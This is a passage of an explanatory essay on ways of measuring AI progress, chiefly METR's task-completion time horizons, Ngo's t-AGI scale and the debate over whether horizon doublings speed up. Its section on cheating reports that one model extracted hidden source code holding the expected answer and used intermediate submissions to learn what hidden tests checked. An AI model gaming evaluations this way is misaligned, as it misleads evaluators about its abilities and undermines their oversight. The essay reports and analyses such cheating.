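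A running score avoids arguments about what counts as an agent, but it doesn't make the steps equal in any sense that matters here. The drop from 0.76 to the middle of the next window is about 0.07, slightly less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki expects this next drop to bring transformative abilities, though he says he doesn't know which. Equal drops don't necessarily take the same resources, and nobody knows how low the score can go.

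Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, so that the logarithms of each model's token probabilities add up to −117. If one model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, they score 0.90 and 0.65, and only the second falls below a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but developers also test on different text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also said the companies' scores aren't directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

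Another weakness, which Pachocki himself lists, is that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. The step from chatbots to reasoners, which Altman said had taken a while, might therefore hardly show up on this scale.

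## Grading by the length of task a system can complete

Grading by task length measures whether a system finishes a whole job, so it captures gains that perplexity misses, such as those from reasoning at length, using tools or correcting mistakes. The difficulty of a job is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed a scale of this kind in 2023, and METR has since used a narrower version to produce one of the best-known charts in AI.

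### Ngo's t-AGI

Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. He ignores how long the AI runs and how many copies of it work at once, because he expects that a system that can do a task at all could nearly always do it with a tiny share of the world's computing power.

| Time t | Tasks on which the system must beat most experts |
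|---|---|
| 1 second | answering trivia questions, recognizing objects in pictures |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text or video, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients |
| 1 day | writing insightful essays, negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
| 1 month | founding a startup, writing an operating system, making scientific discoveries |
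| 1 year | almost everything |

The list stops at a year because people can almost always divide a longer project into parts that can each be done without keeping the whole project in mind. Ngo's example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He judged that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs and were close to being 1-minute AGIs.

Ngo adds a second number to describe systems that outperform any one person. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t, and by superintelligence he usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Nobody could run that test, since humanity as a whole has never worked together on anything. Smaller values of n are more useful. OpenAI's fifth stage covers both a corner shop and a large drug company, but on Ngo's scale the first might need an n of 5 and the second an n of 50,000.

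Ngo's levels are unevenly spaced, like those in the invented example of task lengths. His first two steps each multiply the time by 60, or about 5.9 doublings, while the last three are each at most about 4.4 doublings. If t doubled at regular intervals, progress would appear to speed up after the one-hour level.

Ngo ordered the levels by time because he thinks it is very hard to stay coherent over a long task. People still struggle with it, even though evolution presumably selected for it strongly. The longer a language model works, the further its situation drifts from anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more compute and yields fewer examples, since one attempt at a month-long task takes as long as 167 attempts at hour-long ones. Developers can run many copies in parallel, but they pay for every copy and still have to wait for the first result.

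METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly reported that AI agents in its tests seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step.

### Two tasks that both take a month

Steven Byrnes objected in the comments on Ngo's post that tasks of the same length can differ enormously in how hard they are for a machine. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and had built up a set of concepts specific to that device. If someone suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list the benefits and drawbacks, even if the question had never come up before.

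Summarizing a 10,000-page book also takes a person about a month. Byrnes thought an AI might soon be able to do it, whereas a month of original lidar research was "forever beyond LLMs" (large language models) and would require new algorithms. He based this distinction on whether the person spends the month building new ideas on top of one another or following a long text.

Ngo agreed that one-month tasks would not all become possible at once, but predicted that they would arrive closer together than people would expect without his framework. He also denied that summarizing the book was easy. He thought AI might soon write a passable summary, but an expert who spent a month on the book would explore a rich network of its concepts, much as Byrnes had with the lidar. He expected AI to take significantly longer to beat that expert's summary.

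This reply is consistent with Ngo's definition, which requires a system to beat experts, not merely produce something acceptable. But "closer together than people would expect" is hard to test without a number. Researchers have since measured large gaps. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that time horizons are similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. That is 5 to 7 doublings, or three to four years of progress if each doubling takes seven months.

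Byrnes's stronger claim, that language models will never do original research of this kind, seems less convincing, because an OpenAI model did original work when it disproved a geometry conjecture from 1946. But a single disproof doesn't show that a model can spend weeks building up concepts and then retain them, and GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories gives some reason to doubt that models can.

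### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, not two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

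The AI then attempts the same tasks. METR connects the model to software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions, and usually runs it six or eight times on each task. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also check for runs that passed by cheating.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) sets out the formula in an analysis of its modeling choices, and it simplifies to

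p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates for each model. If t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, the curve is an S that slopes downward. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

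For example, suppose a model attempts five tasks at each of five lengths, six times each, for 30 attempts per length.

| Task length | Successes out of 30 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 15 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6 | 20% |

The curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly, so the 50% time horizon is two hours. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4, which here is 30 minutes. With a steeper slope of β = 2, the 80% horizon would be one hour and the 50% horizon would still be two hours.

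METR estimates the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. The reported range covers 95% of the resulting estimates.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an AI may be much more reliable on some than on others. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

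A long task also has to be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex program in which each fix reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Its tasks therefore test coherence over time, in Ngo's sense, better than a large number of short tasks would.

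In other respects METR's measure is much narrower than t-AGI. Ngo's scale covers most cognitive tasks, but METR's suite is mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Ngo requires the system to beat most experts, while METR requires it to pass an automatic check, and only half the time. So a model with a 12-hour horizon in software might not even be a 1-minute AGI. If its horizon for operating a computer by sight were 100 times shorter, that horizon would be about seven minutes at 50% success, and shorter still at an expert's reliability.

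Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, doesn't show that it can do most things people can do in that time, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss it sensibly. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

The people in METR's tests also know less about the job than an employee would. If a task takes them two hours, that is closer to the time a new hire or freelancer would need, and somebody familiar with the code might finish much sooner.

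### From minutes to hours

The current series uses the 228-task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January as Time Horizon 1.1. The figures below for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from that release.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
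| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, each model's interval overlaps the next one's, so the table is poor evidence about small differences between those models. METR notes that comparisons are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because the models' results on the tasks are correlated. The growth over three years is clear, since the increase would be about 46-fold even if GPT-4's true horizon was at the top of its interval and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom.

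The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 aren't quite comparable, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on March 3, 2026. The old method included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a curve that falls too gently from the model's high success rates on those tasks reaches 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table has the corrected value for Opus 4.6 and uncorrected values for the earlier models, so it may understate the latest jump.

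Changing the tasks can affect a model's measured horizon more than correcting the fit does. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the previous suite of 170 tasks and 55% longer on the new one.

### Three doubling times

METR summarizes the trend by how long the horizon takes to double. The result depends on the year in which the calculation starts.

| Models released since | Doubling time, new suite | Doubling time, old suite | Growth per year, new suite |
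|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 165 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 109 days | 17-fold |

The estimated doubling time is shorter when the starting year is later, which suggests that growth has sped up. But the estimate starting in 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no interval for the one starting in 2024. The long-run figure also combines results from the two suites, because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023.

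The new tasks account for part of the apparent speed-up. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better but concedes that it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The finding that horizons now double every three months is therefore much less certain than the finding that they have doubled every six months since 2019.

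In its note on limits, METR defends the long-run trend because task lengths in the suite vary by a factor of about 10,000. The slope of a line that ends at several hours hardly changes if GPT-2's true horizon was three seconds rather than half a second. Errors at the upper end matter more for the recent trend, because it covers a much smaller range. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

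From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 12 hours in a little over 11 months. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every 97 days. If METR had overestimated the length of its long tasks so much that Opus 4.6's horizon was really 6 hours, the horizon would have doubled only 2.6 times, or once every 134 days. That error alone would remove most of the difference between the recent pace and the pace since 2023.

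### Too few long tasks

A twofold error is plausible. When METR introduced the suite, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR later compared people's times on the same tasks and estimated that 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four.

Errors of this kind bias the longest task lengths upward, because the longest entries in a noisy list will include many that researchers overestimated. METR's analysis suggests that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

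The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and its successors used tasks whose descriptions are partly public, and *how to game the metr plot* criticized the original suite for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of 2025's leading models. A developer who trained on similar problems could raise its model's horizon a great deal, perhaps unintentionally. When METR later left out all the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

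Cotra works at METR, but for these reasons she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She still thought it showed her forecasts had been too cautious. In January she had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, and by February Opus 4.6 had already reached half that.

The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it can't measure a model that completes nearly everything in it. By early 2026, a progress report from METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Two models rated "at least 16 hours" could therefore differ by several doublings in task length.

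Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace most office workers. He objects that METR timed too few people and drew them from a biased sample of its peers. He also objects that the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of ordinary work. They matter less for comparisons between models, because every model faces the same tasks and the same human times. The objections would affect the trend if models were improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

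### Half the time and four-fifths of the time

Success at 50% is a low standard for most work. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which is about the same as the 80% horizon of older models.

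Length alone can't explain a gap this large. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of every task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's was less than a tenth. It must have failed some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, while succeeding at some long ones. A result from outside METR's suite supports this. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours of work it needs, did not correlate with a model's success rate.

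The shape of the curve makes the gap harder to interpret. METR fits only two numbers per model, so results on very easy tasks affect the estimate for very hard ones. METR showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it stayed high for longer and then crossed 50% sooner. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

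Marcus would like to see horizons at success rates of 95% or 99%. METR says it can't measure the 99% horizon without about 300 highly varied tasks at each range of lengths, fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

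Under that expectation, steady doubling of the time horizon and Karpathy's march of nines, in which each nine takes equal work, can describe the same progress. In the worked example, where β is 1, raising a model's success on a given task from 90% to 99% requires its 50% horizon to grow 11-fold, or about 3.5 doublings. That takes 10 months at 89 days per doubling, or nearly two years at 196 days. The next nine, from 99% to 99.9%, takes almost exactly as long. The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape at success rates where nobody has measured it.

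### Whether cheating counts

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
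|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is more than 4.5 doublings above the lowest, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest of METR's three rates. None of the rules for scoring attempts that involve cheating is obviously right. Counting such an attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes the evidence from several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

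METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Stolen answers, for example, don't show that a model can do 11 hours of work. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't significantly ahead of its rivals. This was sensible, but it means the time horizon contributed little to the conclusion.

### A longer ruler

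Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

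*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra is at the upper end of what Cotra thought likely for the end of the year. Faisal's figures are secondhand, and the change of task suite makes them hard to compare with the earlier series.

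Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results fit Byrnes's view that the kind of work matters as well as its length. Developers can train a model on a million programming problems that software checks, but they have no such check for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

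### Task length at work

Two companies have published success rates on their own research work, and these imply much shorter horizons than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight hours, compared with 23% and 13% in March. The agents were therefore still below 50% on two-to-four-hour tasks in October, when METR's newest measured horizons were about a week.

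In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such data that the companies' agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. He estimates that the horizons people project from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times newcomers to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, a task it rates at two hours might rate up to 20 hours on METR's scale. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which messier instructions and stricter standards could plausibly explain.

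OpenAI's figures also show that the choice of success rate can change the apparent speed of progress. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, with task lengths set at the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours and 10 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude, since each curve uses only two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

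Within OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. Success rates differed much more among these kinds of task than between two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, though the monitoring tasks may also be shorter.

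## Whether each doubling of task length gets easier

In 2023 Ngo put AI systems at one second on his t-AGI scale and speculated that t would rise tenfold every 1.5 years, which would put tasks of several days six or seven years away. He called this a very rough ballpark. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that growth would start slowly and then accelerate. He set the two forecasts side by side, filling in Ngo's column himself.

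| Year | Ngo's rate | Kokotajlo's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
| 2027 | 500 seconds | infinite |

The task length in Ngo's column doubles about every five or six months throughout. In Kokotajlo's column, the doubling time falls from 4.4 months between 2024 and 2025 to 2.8 months in the following year, after which the scale ends.

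METR's horizons are far above both columns. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes (nearly 13,000 seconds) in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 12 hours (about 43,000 seconds). But this doesn't settle the argument, because both men were forecasting t for nearly all intellectual tasks, and METR's tasks are mostly software. Kokotajlo also admitted that the two forecasts would hardly differ until it was too late to do much about it.

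METR's series might show whether task length is growing exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the last, or superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time.

### Why later doublings might be easier

Kokotajlo's best-known argument is about very long tasks. It would be strange if an AI that reliably completes tasks that take a professional ten years needed four more doublings, at several months each, to complete tasks that take 160 years. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace is always finite, so if such an AI ever arrives, the doublings must get faster first.

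METR's researchers made the same point in 2025 but didn't forecast from it, because nobody could say whether doublings would speed up by 10% or 20% each time. We also can't tell from the argument when growth would become faster than exponential. It could stay exponential until the horizon reached a year, and then jump.

His other argument is that an AI that can do one-hour tasks but not ten-hour ones must lack some skill that the longer tasks need. Going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks takes many new skills, he argued, but going from one day to ten days takes few. If AI picks up the missing skills at a constant rate, later doublings will take less time.

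Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, explained why the list of skills might get shorter. Long projects repeat the same loop: split the job into parts, try one, notice when it has gone wrong, and revise the plan. Getting better at that loop helps with every long task. Short tasks depend more on specialized knowledge, and each piece of knowledge helps with only a few of them.

The skills argument is plausible for people, but there are reasons to doubt that it applies to language models. Skills come in degrees, so a model might plan 60% as well as a person, then 70%, without ever fully mastering planning. Training material also gets scarcer as tasks get longer. An amateur can often get through a week-long programming job by following tutorials, but nobody has written tutorials for most year-long jobs. The argument works only if a model that learns to plan on day-long tasks can use the same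 ability on month-long ones.

Neither argument relies on AI speeding up AI research. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, treats that speedup separately from doublings getting easier. Automated research would bring a doubling sooner by supplying more research, even if the doubling was as hard as ever, while an easier doubling would require less of it.

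### What a 10% change does

Small changes in difficulty from one doubling to the next add up. Suppose a system has a horizon of 16 hours and the next doubling takes 4 months. It needs seven doublings to reach about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The table gives the total time in months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Horizon reached | Doublings | 10% less each time | Same each time | 10% more each time |
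|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 hours | 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| about 2,000 hours | 7 | 21 | 28 | 38 |
| about 130 working years | 14 | 31 | 56 | 112 |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are two months apart, which is well within the error of any measurement METR has made. After 14 doublings, they are almost seven years apart. All three assumptions can therefore fit the past data and still produce very different forecasts.

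If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is 0.9, rⁿ shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the total can never exceed T/(1 − r), which here is 4/0.1, or 40 months. By month 40, the horizon has doubled infinitely many times. At month 39, it has doubled 35 times and is about 275 million working years. Nobody can say what a task of that length would be, so the formula is at best an approximation over a limited range.

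### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's group used this curve in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecast started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In 45% of its simulations, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before, not counting any further speed-up from AI doing research.

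In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. With the group's settings, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and titotal pointed out that this is true wherever it starts. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes gives the same date. The group had also treated the 10% as exactly known, though the forecast depended heavily on it.

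The other main objection was that too many curves fit the data. METR's series had 11 data points at the time. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to it, each with three adjustable numbers, and they were nearly identical over the past. By 2030, the horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other.

The group paid titotal $500 for finding errors and accepted much of the criticism. A bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research over the following years, and fixing it alone moved the predicted date nine months later. A widely shared graph of the predicted curve had not come from the model. After corrections from titotal and another critic, Lifland's median date for an AI that could outdo a leading company's best programmers moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his estimate of the chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

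But the group still defended superexponential growth, and said it should have given it more than 45% weight. On the nanosecond horizons, it replied that how easy a doubling is should depend on the horizon a system has reached, not on the date, so assuming a shorter starting horizon should also mean assuming a longer first doubling. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and more than 160 years to reach an infinite horizon.

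That answer is good because it removes the absurd result, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% over 5% or 20%. The group agreed that the data were not strong evidence for a bend, and relied on the arguments about infinite horizons and skills.

A later reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, confirmed titotal's point with METR's newer tasks. It fitted four curves that matched the results about equally well.

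| Curve | One-month horizon (average estimate) | 125-year horizon (average estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, which can bend either way | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Steadily accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Leveling off | almost never | almost never |

The reanalysis also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a specific date. The estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start, which means the data contained almost no information about it. The fitted power law curved upward, which mildly supports Kokotajlo. However, the fit left out the oldest models, and a METR researcher replied that the full series since 2019 would probably favor a straight line or a very slight bend.

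### One setting in the newer model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* forecast in December 2025, has a setting called the doubling difficulty growth factor. It works like r in the formula above, but in units of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If one doubling of the horizon takes a tenfold increase in effective compute and the factor is 0.9, the next takes nine-tenths as much on a logarithmic scale, or about an eightfold increase. At a factor of 1, every doubling takes the same multiple, and above 1, each takes a larger multiple than the last. Lifland's central estimate is 0.92.

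This definition separates difficulty from calendar time. With a factor of 0.92, each doubling requires 8% less growth in effective compute than the last. But if effective compute also grows 10% more slowly during each doubling than during the last, each doubling takes about 2% longer, even though it is easier.

The setting greatly affects the forecast. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing his accelerating curve with an exponential one delays an automated coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming, by five years to 2034. If he also assumes that the horizon doubles about every four months, as it seemed to be doing recently, the date is 2030. A reader who set the factor to 1 with a different mix of settings got 2042, and another commenter noted that the factor could move the date anywhere from 2028 to 2049.

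Lifland chose the value mostly by judgment. He ruled out values such as 0.7 partly because they fit past models badly, but his own programming experience suggests that doublings become much easier only once tasks take somewhere between weeks and months. He thinks the need for planning and error-correction grows more between a one-month project and a four-month one than between a one-hour project and a four-hour one. METR's series had reached only a few hours when he chose the value, so it could hardly have tested that intuition.

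Kokotajlo is also unsure what horizon an automated coder needs. He has asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The longer the required horizon, the more the factor matters, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

### A bend in the ruler

The horizon may rise sharply without a similar jump in AI's abilities. One commenter on METR's results suggested measuring chess programs by how long a grandmaster would have to think per move to beat the best program. That number would have climbed for decades and gone to infinity shortly after Deep Blue, because no amount of thinking would have been enough. Chess ratings show no such jump. On the figures given earlier, machines gained 58 points a year in the two decades before they passed the best human and 47 a year afterward.

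Time horizons use human time in the same way, so their trend could curve simply because people are no longer part of the comparison. AI Futures Project seems to accept part of this. Lifland's best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, an ability score fitted to results from many benchmarks, will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If so, the same improvement would look steady on the index and accelerating on METR's chart.

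This limits the infinite-horizon argument's use in forecasting. It shows that an exponential curve can't reach an infinite horizon. But telling someone who expected AGI at a one-year horizon that it really requires an infinite one adds a condition and gives them no reason to expect AGI sooner. The skills argument is more useful here because, if correct, it means the system has less left to learn.

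AGI may not need an infinite horizon. METR defines a horizon as the task length at which an AI succeeds at a fixed rate, usually 50%, and people fail at long tasks too. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many capable mathematicians had tried and failed. An AI that solved half of such problems would be better at them than any person, even though its horizon would be only seven years. Kokotajlo granted that if horizons are defined this way, an AI with some finite but unknown horizon would match the best humans.

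*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI with the success rate of METR's human testers at each task length instead of with a fixed percentage. On that basis it forecasts human-level horizons in about 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty, but it concludes that superexponential growth on METR's own measure is not yet very well supported. METR puts little weight on its human success rates because the testers had weak incentives to finish the long tasks. If testers give up early, the human success rate falls and the AI looks better by comparison.

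### Doubling the horizon by halving the failures

A different approach is to ask why systems fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, counted in the time a person would need. If that failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of completing a task of length t is

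S(t) = e^(−λt)

Setting this to one half gives the 50% horizon, ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. The 80% horizon is −ln 0.8/λ, or about 0.22/λ, which is 0.32 of the 50% horizon whatever λ is. Both horizons therefore double exactly when the failure rate halves, which would explain why METR's first paper found them growing at almost the same pace.

On this model, a 16-hour horizon means a failure rate of 4.3% an hour, and a 2,000-hour horizon means 0.035%. Reaching the longer horizon requires removing more than 99% of the failures, or two of Karpathy's nines.

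Whether each halving of the failure rate is easier than the last depends on what causes the failures. Suppose ten kinds of mistake are equally common and developers fix one every four months. The first halving takes 20 months, the next takes 10 and the one after that takes 5. After 40 months, no failures are left and the horizon is infinite. This example illustrates Kokotajlo's skills argument in its simplest form.

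Suppose instead that developers face a long list of mistakes, each half as common as the one before, and fix the most common first. Each fix halves the remaining failures, so if each takes four months, the horizon doubles every four months indefinitely. If rarer mistakes take longer to fix because developers see fewer examples of them, the doublings get harder. Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars, where each extra nine of reliability took the same work, is closer to this second list than to the ten equal mistakes.

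People don't seem to fail at a constant rate. METR's testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than a fifth of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Under a constant rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, so they would have succeeded 25% of the time at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12. (Ord's essay gives 6% for 12 hours, which understates the gap.) This may be because people are better at recovering from their mistakes. But the testers also varied in ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each one failed at a constant rate.

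In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for AI as well. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)^k)

where τ sets the time scale and k describes how the failure rate changes during a task. At k = 1 it is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is only 15% of the 50% horizon, and doubling the horizon means cutting the failure rate at every point in the task by about a third instead of a half.

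AI's k barely changed as models improved. Almost all the progress came from changes in the other number, which lower the failure rate by the same proportion throughout the task. If newer models had been gaining the skills that matter most in long tasks, such as noticing and repairing earlier errors, k would probably have moved toward the human value. The lack of movement is some evidence against the skills argument at the lengths tested so far, though not strong evidence, because the estimates for individual models are noisy. Ord had been quite sure that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a more human-like k, and was puzzled when it didn't.

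### The compute behind each doubling

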